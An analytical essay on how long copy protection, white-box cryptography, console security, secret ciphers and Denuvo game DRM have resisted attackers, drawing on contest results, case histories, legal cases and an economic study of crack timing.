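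Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg wrote the winning program. It had about 28 megabytes of source code, with some 1,200 small functions under random names. Only 210 of the functions were useful, and those were copies of 20 distinct functions. An outer layer of virtualization hid a program that carried out 4,096 encryptions in parallel, three with the real key and the rest with fake ones. Goubin and colleagues removed the layers until they had a single circuit of about 600,000 logic gates, found that more than half of the gates were unnecessary, and recovered the key using algebra.

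Nobody else broke that program during the contest. The runner-up's program was also broken by only one contestant, a member of the winning design team. If these two teams had not attacked, both programs might have survived to the end, and the organisers would have reported that two designs resisted nearly 200 contestants.

### How many fell to automatic tools

Attackers broke all 94 programs, most of them within a day, but this result makes white-box protection look worse than it was. Alpírez Bock and Treff found in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* that 37 of the programs were ordinary AES with no white-box protection. Of the 57 that had some, 13 lasted at least a day, which is 23% of the protected programs, compared with 14% of all 94.

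They also measured how many programs an attacker could break without reading the code. One fully automated attack, which looks for statistical traces of the key in the values a program computes, broke 50 programs, including the 37 unprotected ones. Another, which introduces errors into the calculation and studies the faulty results, broke 14 more. With small manual changes or a heavier version of the statistical attack, they broke another 13, for a total of 77 of the 94.

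Tests with standard tools can still make a program look stronger than it is. The heavier statistical attack took about 16 hours on the one program that needed it, but a contestant had broken that program in 1 hour and 18 minutes. A designer who tested it only with that attack would have overestimated the time needed to break it by a factor of about 12.

### The later contests

| Year | Secret to recover | Programs | Result | Longest survival |
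|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES key | 94 | All broken during the contest | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES key | 27 | 24 broken during the contest, 3 afterwards | At least 51 days |
| 2021 | Signing key | 97 | All broken during the contest | 35 hours |
| 2024 | Signing key | 47 | All broken during the contest | Almost 5 days |

The organisers of the second WhibOx contest (2019) changed the rules so that small, fast programs earned points more quickly. A program too large or slow for a phone is of little use to a company, however long it resists attack. There were far fewer entries than in the first contest, and three were still unbroken when the contest closed on 21 August. Alpírez Bock and Treff give their survival times as 51, 50 and 30 days. These are presumably minimum times, counted up to the close.

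Goubin, Rivain and Wang later broke all three in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (June 2020). The paper appeared ten months after the contest closed, so the keys may have stayed secret for most of a year. However, it isn't known how hard anyone tried to find them once there were no more points to win.

Designers and attackers responded to each other's work, with each step taking about a year. Goubin's team broke the 2017 winner with an algebraic attack. Biryukov and Udovenko published a defence against such attacks in 2018 and won again in 2019. The last step was the 2020 paper, which introduced an attack on combinations of this defence with older ones. This exchange is perhaps a better guide to the strength of a well-designed protection than the typical survival time, which mostly reflects weak entries.

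In 2021 the organisers replaced AES with ECDSA, a standard method of signing digital messages, and the longest time any program survived fell from weeks to hours. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 teams broke all 97 programs, each within 35 hours.

ECDSA is harder to protect because every signature needs a new, unpredictable secret number. If a program uses the same number for two different messages, anyone can calculate the signing key from the two signatures. Programs normally get this number from the computer's random number generator, but a man-at-the-end attacker can make the generator return the same value every time. Designers therefore had to derive the number from the message, and many did it badly. Barbu and colleagues found that flaws in these numbers were enough to break 72% of the programs. Designers also had almost no published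 research on protecting ECDSA to draw on, while researchers had been working on protecting AES since the early 2000s.

The best entry in the 2024 WhibOx contest survived almost five days, which is consistent with the scores. It earned 224.03 points (WhibOx contest, 2024), about 11 times the 2021 winner's 20.39 (WhibOx contest, 2021). Points grew with the square of the time survived, so if both programs earned them at the same rate, the 2024 winner lasted about 3.3 times the 2021 winner's 35 hours, or just under five days.

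A team from IDEMIA, a French security company, wrote the 2024 winner, and a team mostly from Germany's federal office for information security wrote the runner-up. Each team earned its best attacking score by breaking the other's program.

### Labour and elapsed time

Automation can save an attacker a lot of work without making the first break come much sooner. If an expert needs 100 hours to break a program and 90 of them are routine reading and tracing, a tool that does the routine part in an hour cuts the total to 11 hours. The same tool saves very little time if the expert spends most of the 100 hours looking for an idea.

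In the 2021 contest, IDEMIA's team decided that reading so many obfuscated programs one at a time would take too long, so it built automated attacks that it could run on all of them. It broke 92 of the 97 programs, more than any other team. The winning designers had entered two programs. According to Barbu and colleagues, automated attacks could break one of them directly but worked on the other only after somebody had reverse engineered it.

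The last of the four contests closed on 1 September 2024, so all these times come from people using conventional tools, with little or no help from AI. AI systems that can read code would probably shorten the routine part of the work most, since many copies can work on different parts of a program at once. They would make less difference to a design like the 2019 winner, which researchers broke only after finding a new kind of attack, unless they can also find such attacks. They may be able to, since AI models have already produced new proofs in cryptography. The contest times are best read as upper estimates of how long the same designs would last today.

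### From small programs to commercial products

Viticchié and colleagues argue that using students does little harm to their result, because they compared students with other students. Obfuscation that makes a novice six times slower might also make an expert six times slower, if it adds work in proportion to the attacker's normal effort. But much of the added effort goes into learning how the protection works, and an expert has to learn that only once. Someone who spends ten hours writing a tool to undo VarMerge, and then uses it on 100 programs, has spent an average of six extra minutes on each.

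The small size of the programs is also a problem. In a program of 62 lines the attacker knows roughly where to look, whereas much of the professionals' work was finding the right part of a large application. A student experiment can reasonably show that one technique delays attackers more than another on a small task, but not whether a commercial product will resist attack for a week or a year.

The contests also differed from commercial practice in ways that helped the attackers, so commercial protections should last longer than contest entries. The attackers received scrambled source code, while a customer usually gets only machine code. They knew which algorithm the program used and could tell immediately whether they had found the right key. A commercial product would normally surround its white-box code with anti-debugging, integrity checks and hundreds of thousands of lines of other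 software, and might tie the key to one device or check it with a server.

On the other hand, the prizes in 2021 and 2024 came to $2,000 a year, while the key to a film service or a payment system could be worth far more to a criminal. The contests lasted only a few months, while products stay on sale for years. Every contest entry could also be a new design. But a vendor of protection tools sells much the same technology to many customers, so what attackers learn from one product may help them with the next.

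Alpírez Bock and Treff suggest that a company could accept protection that lasts only several days if it replaces the program before anyone breaks it and uses a different design strategy for each new version. For this purpose, they were more interested in the 2017 runner-up than in the winner, because the runner-up lasted 12 days and was smaller and faster. The plan depends on knowing roughly how long each version will last. In 2017, attackers broke 44 of the 57 protected programs within a day, which the programs' designers presumably hadn't expected.

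## The record of discs, streaming video, consoles and secret ciphers

Commercial protections have mostly outlasted the contest entries, some by months and a few by decades. The dates below mark the first public break that gave outsiders something useful, though for several products it is debatable which break that was.

| Protection | Launch | First public break | What failed | Could the owner renew it? |
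|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD) | About 1996 | October 1999 | Poorly hidden keys in a software player, then a weak cipher | No |
| HDCP 1 (video cables) | 2000 | September 2010 | Somebody published the master key | Only with new equipment |
| AACS (HD DVD, Blu-ray) | April 2006 | December 2006 | Keys readable in the memory of software players | Yes, for new discs |
| BD+ (Blu-ray) | October 2007 | March 2008 | A company imitated the player that BD+ expects | Yes, for new discs |
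| Widevine L3 (streaming, software) | Early 2010s | 2016 (video), 2019 (key) | Decrypted video in a cache, then white-box code | Yes |
| Widevine L1 (streaming, hardware) | Early 2010s | 2021 | A key inside the phone's protected hardware | Partly |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 | The disc drive's software, then the system software | Partly |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | The system software, then Sony's signing key | Partly |
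| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Start-up code fixed in the chip | Only in new consoles |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2026 | Start-up code fixed in the chip | No, on the original model |
| A5/1 (mobile calls) | 1987 | 1999 | Reverse engineering of a phone | Only with a different cipher |
| MIFARE Classic (access cards) | 1994 | December 2007 | Inspection of the chip under a microscope | Only with new cards |
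| TETRA ciphers (emergency radio) | 1995 | July 2023 | Extraction from a radio | Partly |

Attackers have broken everything in this table, but products often become well known because somebody breaks them, so the table can't show how long a typical protection lasts. It is more useful for comparing products that differ in one important respect.

### CSS had no repair

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted the film on a DVD. The disc also held many encrypted copies of the key to the disc, one for each player key. Every licensed manufacturer received a player key, which its machines used to unlock one of the copies. Film companies could in principle have shut out one manufacturer by leaving its copy off new discs.

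In September 1999 an anonymous programmer known as "the nomad" worked out the algorithm from Xing's software player, which barely hid its keys. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, added a graphical interface and released the result on 6 October as a free Windows program called DeCSS.

Leaving Xing's key off new discs would not have helped for long. Once the source code leaked later that month, anyone could study the cipher, and it was weak. Its keys were 40 bits long, so there were about 1.1 trillion of them, and a fast home computer of the time could try them all within 24 hours. Cryptanalysts soon found quicker methods. The only real fix was a new cipher, but existing DVD players couldn't have played discs that used it.

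### AACS could revoke keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected HD DVD and Blu-ray, used the public AES cipher with 128-bit keys. Trying every possible key at 13 million a second would take more than 10²³ years. Attackers therefore had to take keys from players, which the designers had planned for.

Key revocation means issuing new discs that a stolen key can't open, while everyone else's players still can. Suppose there are eight players, arranged in a tree:

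```
                 all eight
            /                \
         1–4                  5–8
        /    \               /    \
     1–2      3–4         5–6      7–8
    /  \     /  \        /  \     /  \
   1    2   3    4      5    6   7    8
```

Every point on the tree has its own key, and each player holds the keys on its path to the top. Player 3 has the keys for "3", "3–4", "1–4" and "all eight". At first, a disc needs only one copy of its film key, encrypted with the "all eight" key. If attackers publish player 3's keys, new discs carry three copies instead, one encrypted with each of the keys for "1–2", "4" and "5–8". Every player except player 3 can decrypt one of them.

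Shutting out one player out of a billion takes about 30 copies instead of a billion. AACS used a more efficient version of this idea. However, revocation doesn't protect discs already sold, which the stolen keys will always open.

The first test came within months, in December 2006, when a programmer using the name muslix64 released a program that could decrypt HD DVDs if the user supplied the key for each film. Others found such keys by using debuggers to inspect the memory of software players. On 13 February 2007 they found a key that worked on every disc released up to then.

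The AACS consortium announced on 16 April that it had revoked the keys of two software players, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Their users had to install an update to watch new films. Discs with the new keys went on sale on 22 May, 98 days after the February break, but attackers had already defeated the new version on 17 May.

| AACS key version | First discs | Public break | Time it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
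| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | Broken 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Less than a day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

The dates for versions 7 and 8 show when AnyDVD HD, a commercial copying program, could handle the discs, while those for versions 9 and 12 show when hobbyists on a public forum succeeded. Customers of the commercial program may have been copying version 9 and 12 discs months earlier, so these last two versions may not have been as much stronger as they look.

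Renewal made attackers repeat their work, and the version numbers have since passed 80. But a small company could do that work for all its customers and send them the result as an update. AACS probably made copying less convenient but not rare.

BD+ gave studios another way to renew protection. Each disc carried a small program, which the studio could change with every film. The program ran on a virtual machine in the player, where it could check for tampering and repair video that the studio had deliberately damaged. One industry analyst predicted that BD+ would hold for ten years, but about five months after the first discs appeared, SlySoft, the maker of AnyDVD HD, announced that it had broken BD+. New BD+ programs delayed the copying tools again, but always for far less than ten years.

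Revocation stops working once attackers can generate new valid keys, as happened with HDCP, which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Its administrators could blacklist individual devices, but they had calculated every device's keys from the same secret master table. In 2001 cryptographers showed that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct this table. Somebody published the table in 2010, and since then anyone has been able to generate as many valid device keys as they like.

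### Secrets in hardware

Widevine, Google's system for protecting streaming video, allows an unusually direct comparison of software and hardware protection. At its L3 level, ordinary software decrypts the video, while at L1 the video is decrypted in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor similar to the enclaves proposed for protecting AI weights. Streaming services usually reserve their best picture quality for L1, so pirates have more to gain from breaking it.

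In 2016 researchers at Ben-Gurion University found they could collect L3 video after Widevine had decrypted it. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan recovered an L3 key in what he described as a few evenings of work. He used a fault attack on white-box AES, the same general kind that broke many of the 2017 WhibOx entries. The first public recovery of an L1 key came in 2021. L1's hardware protection therefore lasted about two years longer than L3's software protection, or five if the 2016 flaw counts, even though L1 protected the more valuable video. This evidence covers only one product, though, and an L1 break on one phone doesn't necessarily work on another.

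The Xbox One is the best example of protection by hardware. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes a console in which Microsoft could replace almost every layer of software, and breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt the next. Microsoft couldn't replace a small piece of start-up code built permanently into the processor, which it had designed to withstand physical tampering. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explained that the design also treated everything the processor read from storage or memory as untrusted.

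Markus Gaasedelen broke that start-up code in 2026 by interfering with the processor's power supply. According to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026), the attack requires soldering, works only on the original model and allows full decryption of the console's games. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* also describes it as an attack on code in the silicon. Putting the code there made the protection durable, but it apparently also prevents Microsoft from fixing the flaw with an update.

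Building protection into hardware doesn't guarantee that it will last. The original Switch also started from code fixed in its chip, and a flaw in that code gave hackers control after 13 months. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it hadn't built yet. Trent (2019) uses the Switch in *The Power of Physical Access* to argue that man-at-the-end attackers always win, even with little or no funding.

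A secret can also stay hidden long after people have bypassed the protection it belongs to. *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* (Leong, 2026) reports that one person spent four years on a security chip in the PlayStation 2. Pirates had been running copied games on that console since the early 2000s without knowing the chip's secrets.

### Few people with a reason to attack

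*Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) lists how long it took outsiders to run their own software on a dozen devices, mostly consoles and Apple products. The median was about three months. Better security generally lasted longer, with two exceptions.

The GameCube had weak security but was not hacked for 12 months, whereas the better-protected Xbox, released the same year, was hacked after only four. Steil thinks hackers neglected the GameCube because the Xbox was more powerful.

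The PlayStation 3's protection lasted almost four years. Sony had let owners install Linux, a free operating system, from the start. Steil argues that this removed the main motive for an attack, because hackers who break into consoles usually want to run their own programs, and piracy follows as a side effect.

Sony's next change of policy created something close to an experiment. In September 2009 it released a slimmer model without the Linux option, and in April 2010 an update removed the option from older consoles. A device that allowed piracy went on sale in August 2010. In December, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) presented a much deeper break. The slides describe the console as "hacked after it was closed" and put the delay at 12 months, the same as for the Xbox 360. The games magazine The Escapist reported that the group wanted to restore Linux and had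 no interest in piracy.

This is good evidence that motive matters, but Steil goes too far in claiming that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux. People commenting on his post pointed out that the August device was plainly meant for piracy and must have taken months to develop. His table also leaves out the 2006 attack on the Xbox 360's disc drive, whose purpose was to play copied games. The hacker George Hotz had used the Linux option as a way into the PlayStation 3 in January 2010, so allowing Linux gave attackers a starting point as well as less reason to attack.

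It is hard to tell whether the Xbox One survived because of its hardware or because hackers had less motive to attack it. Kotaku reports an argument that Microsoft weakened the motive in 2016 by letting owners install their own apps and emulators in a developer mode. But the console had already survived for more than two years by then. The rival PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month and had been cracked by 2016, according to Kotaku, although Chen still called it uncracked in 2019. The comparison slightly favours the hardware explanation, but the PlayStation 4 also sold twice as many units and so attracted more attention.

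The evidence fits a combination of lack of interest and good hardware. Even a weak product can stay unbroken for a year or so, until somebody wants to break it. Good hardware makes the work slow and expensive even for a skilled, determined person.

Neither explanation covers the worst failure of the PlayStation 3. The console ran only programs that Sony had digitally signed, using a private key that it never put in any console. Schneier (2011), in *Sony PS3 Security Broken*, blamed Sony's random number generator. According to The Escapist, Sony used the same supposedly random number for every signature, the kind of flaw that later exposed most of the keys in the 2021 WhibOx contest. No hardware in the console could have prevented this, because the signatures themselves had revealed the key. In this respect, it is the closest case here to a hosted AI model.

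### Console breaks in autumn 2026

Hackers broke the protection on several consoles within a few weeks in 2026. *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* (Connor, 2026) describes a tool that works on a wide range of PlayStation 5 system versions. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) reports a lasting break of the Xbox 360's protection using only software.

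Sammy Hajhamid announced the first software-only jailbreak of the Switch 2 in October, 16 months after the console went on sale. *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* (Harper, 2026) reports that Hajhamid used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help. *Switch 2 Jailbroken* (Handheld Spot, 2026) calls the jailbreak a research demonstration because the user has to repeat it each time the console is switched on. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that an update had apparently fixed the vulnerability by 10 November, less than three weeks after the announcement.

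*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) links the wider surge in console hacking to AI tools. The timing could still be a coincidence, since the Switch 2 break is the only one of these with a specific report of AI help. But if AI lets less skilled people do this work, products that have survived because few experts cared about them are likely to be broken first.

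### Ciphers that nobody could inspect

Some of the secrets that lasted longest were encryption algorithms built into phones, cards and radios. These algorithms protected people other than the attacker, so most users had no reason to take their devices apart.

A5/1 encrypts calls between a mobile phone and the nearest mast. Its designers finished it in 1987, an outline leaked in 1994, and Marc Briceno reconstructed the full algorithm from a phone in 1999. Cryptanalysts published serious attacks within months, but the tools to carry them out took another decade. Frank Stevenson, who had also found weaknesses in CSS, released some of those tools in July 2010. The full algorithm therefore stayed secret for 12 years, and A5/1 remained difficult for outsiders to break for about 23.

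People in many cities used MIFARE Classic cards to open doors and pay fares. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had reconstructed much of the cards' secret cipher by photographing the layers of a chip. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the cipher independently and found ways to copy cards. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing, but the court refused in July 2008. Transport companies then had to replace cards and readers, which took years.

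The ciphers in the TETRA radio standard, which police forces and emergency services use, stayed secret from 1995 until 2023. The Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and found that one of them, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try all 4.3 billion possibilities in about a minute. The standards body said the design had to satisfy export controls, so some people presumably knew about the weakness from the beginning.

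TETRA's 28 years are therefore a poor measure of how long its users were safe. Secrecy kept independent experts from finding the flaw and warning users, while an intelligence service that had obtained the cipher could have secretly listened in. ETSI, the standards body, decided later in 2023 to publish the algorithms.

### The US ban on circumvention

Companies can also go to court when their technical protections fail. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It separately bans making or distributing tools for that purpose. The law has exceptions, including one for making programs work together and temporary ones that the government reviews every three years.

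The first major test came in January 2000, when eight film studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, and two other people for posting DeCSS. The defence argued that Linux users needed DeCSS to watch DVDs they had bought, because no licensed player existed for Linux. The judge rejected this, noting that DeCSS ran on Windows, and prohibited Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies. An appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2001.

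The studios won the case, but too late to contain DeCSS. The first legal threats had arrived in early November 1999, about a month after its release, and supporters immediately began putting copies on other sites. Programmers wrote hundreds of equivalents. Others protested by turning the algorithm into a haiku and music, and by printing it on T-shirts. In a separate case in California, the DVD industry's licensing body tried to protect CSS as a trade secret, but an appeals court held in 2004 that DeCSS had already spread too widely to justify an injunction.

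Johansen was acquitted in Norway. Volunteers still maintain a free DVD decryption library, which they last updated in July 2026. The legal campaign may have made DeCSS better known. Similarly, in 2007 the AACS consortium demanded that websites remove a leaked key, and users responded by posting it widely.

The ban had more effect on businesses, which are easy to find and have money to lose. The US company 321 Studios had to stop selling its DVD-copying program in 2004, and a court blocked a similar product from RealNetworks in 2009. The ban also discouraged research. In 2001 the cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP but wouldn't publish the details, because he feared prosecution when he travelled to the United States. Withholding them didn't make HDCP any harder for others to break.

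## The record of copy protection for PC games

A big PC game earns much of its money in the first weeks after release, so copy protection can pay for itself even if someone breaks it a few months later. Denuvo, the leading product of the past decade, usually lasted a few months. In early 2026, a new kind of attack cut that to hours.

### Disc checks, SecuROM and StarForce

Early protections checked whether the original disc was in the drive. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* estimates that someone with moderate skills could get past such a check in an afternoon. Like the 30-day trial check, it relied on a comparison that an attacker could remove.

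StarForce, a Russian product, checked the disc for physical features that ordinary burners couldn't reproduce, and it installed its own low-level driver in Windows. It prevented piracy of *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* (2005) for more than a year. But customers blamed it for damaging their computers, and the game's publisher, Ubisoft, stopped using StarForce in 2006.

SecuROM, from a Sony subsidiary, added online activation. Electronic Arts used it in 2008 to limit each copy of *Spore* to three activations, but a crack was circulating before the game went on sale, so the limit affected only people who had paid. Denuvo grew out of the same Sony business.

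### How Denuvo ties a game to one computer

Denuvo's activation server calculates each licence from details of the customer's computer. The software keeps reading those details while the game runs and combines them with the licence.

Denuvo entangles these readings with the game's own code. Here is an invented and greatly simplified line that sets how high a character can jump:

```
jump_height = 40 + read_machine() - licence
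```

On the buyer's computer, `read_machine()` returns the number in the licence, so the two cancel out and the jump height is 40. On another computer they don't cancel out, and the character may jump through the ceiling or never leave the ground. The line contains no comparison that an attacker could delete. To remove the licence, the attacker has to work out that the height should be 40, and then do the same for every other line of this kind.

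Obfuscation and virtualization make such lines hard to find. Antipov writes in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* ("Why Denuvo is so hard to crack", 2026) that an attacker who understands one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks and false branches.

A crack has to replace all these calculations, while a bypass leaves them in place and makes the computer look like the one the licence describes. Adding a thousand more lines like the one above would therefore make a crack take far more work, but would do little against a bypass that supplies the correct number to all of them.

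Copy protection also inconveniences paying customers. Tom's Hardware lists activation limits, a requirement to connect to Denuvo's servers, and complaints of stuttering, which Denuvo denies causing. If the servers shut down, games that still use Denuvo may stop working.

### A handful of crackers

The history by Tom's Hardware gives roughly these delays before a crack appeared:

| Period | Delay | What had changed |
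|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | About a month | Denuvo was new |
| Until 2017 | Up to a year and a half | Denuvo's first major upgrade |
| 2017 | Down to a day or less | Cracking groups had mastered the upgrade |
| 2018–2019 | Weeks or months | Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation |
| 2020–2025 | Many months, and most games remained uncracked | Almost nobody was still making cracks |

Denuvo seemed to have failed by October 2017, when *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) appeared on Schneier on Security. One reader commented that a single day of protection was worse than none, because the publisher still had to pay for the licence and deal with angry customers.

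Denuvo recovered because it could replace its software quickly. When CPY, an Italian group, broke version 4.8, the company had already prepared a successor. According to TechPowerUp, it also updated a game already on sale. An update protects future releases, which publishers care about most, but it can't recall cracked copies.

The scarcity of cracks from 2020 to 2025 is harder to interpret. Denuvo had become very difficult to crack, but Tom's Hardware counts only two people who were apparently trying, first Empress and then voices38. The work takes rare skill, patience and a lot of free time, and it usually earns little or no money. Another capable attacker, the Bulgarian programmer Voksi, had stopped after a police raid in 2018 that followed a complaint from Denuvo.

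With so few attackers, many games probably survived because nobody got round to attacking them. Denuvo's record in these years is therefore weak evidence of how long it would have lasted against ten people as good as voices38.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much money the delay saves. His study covered 86 games with Denuvo that were released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. According to heise's *Games*, he compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar uncracked games.

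This comparison works only if crackers don't pick games that were going to sell badly anyway. Volckmann tested whether price, user ratings and other features predicted an early crack, and found that none did. TechSpot reports that the timing of cracks looked random among games that interested cracking groups.

Most publishers don't release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated relative revenue from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of players. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* puts the average loss after a crack at about 19% of weekly revenue.

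The effect on total revenue depends on when the crack comes. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives Volckmann's estimates for three dates, which for a game expected to earn $100 million would mean:

| Time of crack | Loss | Revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | $20 million | $80 million |
| Six weeks after release | $5 million | $95 million |
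| Twelve weeks after release | Almost nothing | About $100 million |

The first six weeks of protection are therefore worth about $15 million to this publisher, and the next six about $5 million. After twelve weeks, there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", according to the study, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

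Denuvo usually lasted long enough to be worth having. Mein-MMO's *“20 Percent”* reports that three-quarters of the games held out for about seven weeks and half for five months. If a quarter of such $100 million games lost the full $20 million and the rest lost $5 million each, the average loss would be

```
0.25 × $20 million + 0.75 × $5 million = $8.75 million
```

This overstates the loss, because few games were cracked in the first week and many remained uncracked well beyond the twelfth. If an unprotected game loses $20 million, Denuvo saves at least $11 million on average, before subtracting its fees. That figure is consistent with Volckmann's estimate, reported by TechSpot, that Denuvo protected about 15% of total revenue across the sample.

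Publishers already behave much as the study recommends. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix have all removed Denuvo from games some months after release. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Denuvo charges by the month or by the activation, which would give publishers another reason to remove it.

### How far to trust the 20%

The estimates depend heavily on reviews and player counts, which are imperfect substitutes for sales figures. The study by Zike Cao listed by Rotterdam School of Management found that Denuvo significantly lowers users' ratings on the review site Metacritic. If some Steam users also write reviews to protest Denuvo, and stop once a crack appears, the number of new reviews could fall even if sales did not.

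The 12-week limit may also be too early. If a crack costs 19% of all later revenue, a $5 million loss from a crack at week six means that about $26 million of sales were still to come (5 ÷ 0.19). By the same reasoning, a loss near zero at week 12 means that almost no sales were left. But many games sell for years at a discount, and people may keep buying a game long after they stop reviewing it. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *But removing Denuvo DRM after 12 weeks* who had read the paper says it includes the caveat that estimating revenue from new reviews overstates the fall.

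The same commenter objects that the figure for an immediate crack is partly an extrapolation, because very few of the games were cracked in the first two weeks. The objection seems right. If three-quarters of the 86 games lasted seven weeks, only about 21 were cracked sooner, and fewer still in the release week.

A more basic problem is that every game in the sample had Denuvo. The study can estimate what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but not how the game would have sold without it. Some people refuse to buy games with Denuvo, and others may feel more justified in pirating them. Leaving Denuvo out might win back some of these people, which would make its true benefit smaller than 15%.

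By contrast, an earlier study for the European Commission, summarised in Copyright Evidence's *Van der Ende et al (2014)*, found no robust evidence that piracy reduces legal sales in general, and for games piracy even appeared to increase them. GamesIndustry.biz's *EU Commission* gives the effect for games as 24 extra legal transactions for every 100 illegal ones. The industry's trade body replied in Video Games Europe's *European copyright infringements study lacks understanding of industry sales and economics* that the researchers had warned against attaching much significance to these estimates.

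The two findings don't really conflict, because the European study estimated the effect of game piracy in general, while Volckmann studied the launch of games whose publishers had thought protection worth buying. Volckmann's evidence is better for that narrower case, though the 20% is best treated as a rough figure for the worst outcome.

### An attack from beneath Windows

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a bypass for *Persona 5 Royal* that used a hypervisor. A hypervisor is a layer of software between the hardware and the operating system, normally used to run several operating systems on one computer. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program on Windows and has to rely on information from the layers below it. The bypass intercepts Denuvo's readings of the processor and returns false ones, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026).

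A traditional crack could take months of reverse engineering. The new bypasses were much easier to make, so pirates got games much sooner after release. They had *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release in early 2026, or within one hour according to Tom's Hardware, and *Crimson Desert* on its first day. They also began bypassing the protection on older games that had never been cracked. Many of the bypasses appeared under the name DenuvOwO, and TechSpot reported that tens of them were coming out under that name each day.

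To use the technique, people had to switch off important Windows security features and give an unknown programmer's software almost complete control of their computers. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games as smaller downloads, refused to distribute such releases until later versions needed fewer security features turned off. Even then, FitGirl labelled them clearly and promised to replace them with ordinary cracks when possible. Some pirates presumably avoided these releases, so a bypass on release day may cost a publisher less than the 20% that Volckmann estimated for a crack.

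In April, members of CrackWatch, a Reddit forum that tracks the status of protected games, reported that every Denuvo game outside virtual reality had been cracked or bypassed. According to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*, some of these games had only been bypassed, with Denuvo still in place. HotHardware limits the claim to single-player games, which is more plausible because a pirated copy of an online game is of little use if the publisher's server rejects it.

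The bypass for Capcom's *Pragmata* appeared before the game went on sale. DSOGaming pointed out that it was "not a proper crack", but the distinction hardly mattered for a publisher trying to protect the launch period.

Denuvo had spent more than a decade making its code harder to take apart. This still worked against people who tried to do that, but not against those who left the code alone and falsified the information it received from the layers of the system below it.

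### Irdeto's options

Irdeto, the security company that had bought Denuvo, promised updated versions in March. It said the updates would not slow games down or require Denuvo to run beneath Windows. Kirigiri, one of the bypass developers, thought Denuvo could never properly detect the bypass while running above it.

Irdeto's other options included looking for indirect signs of a hypervisor and requiring games to contact a server more often. HotHardware passed on a report that some games might need an online check every 14 days. Each option risks inconveniencing paying customers, who may have a legitimate hypervisor on their computers or no internet connection for a few weeks. Some anti-cheat programs run at a deeper level of the system, but Irdeto had ruled that out for Denuvo.

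*Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* apparently had stronger protection, an early sign of improvement. TechSpot reports that DenuvOwO needed a few days to bypass it instead of a few hours. That is still far short of the six weeks that would save most of the money in Volckmann's estimates.

### Full cracks return

Meanwhile voices38 was getting faster at removing Denuvo altogether. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End* calls a full crack within weeks of launch "unheard of". That was true of recent years, but full cracks did appear that quickly in 2017. In community tests, the cracked game ran more smoothly than the retail and bypassed versions.

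voices38 removed the protection from *Pragmata* in only a month, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). PlayGround.ru's *voices38 о возможных улучшениях защиты Denuvo* reports that voices38, asked what would happen if Irdeto seriously improved Denuvo, told users that new vulnerabilities would turn up.

In early September, voices38 published five Denuvo cracks at once after a 21-day pause. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, attributes the pace to tools that had apparently become highly effective. The IDEMIA team in the 2021 WhibOx contest had similarly gained speed by building attacks that it could use on many programs.

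Others were also cracking games again. A cracker called 0xZeOn cracked *Far Cry 5*, and later in the month the group RUNE removed both Denuvo and VMProtect, a separate obfuscation product, from *Assassin's Creed Mirage*. *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect* (Kicevski, 2026) describes that release as a proof of concept.

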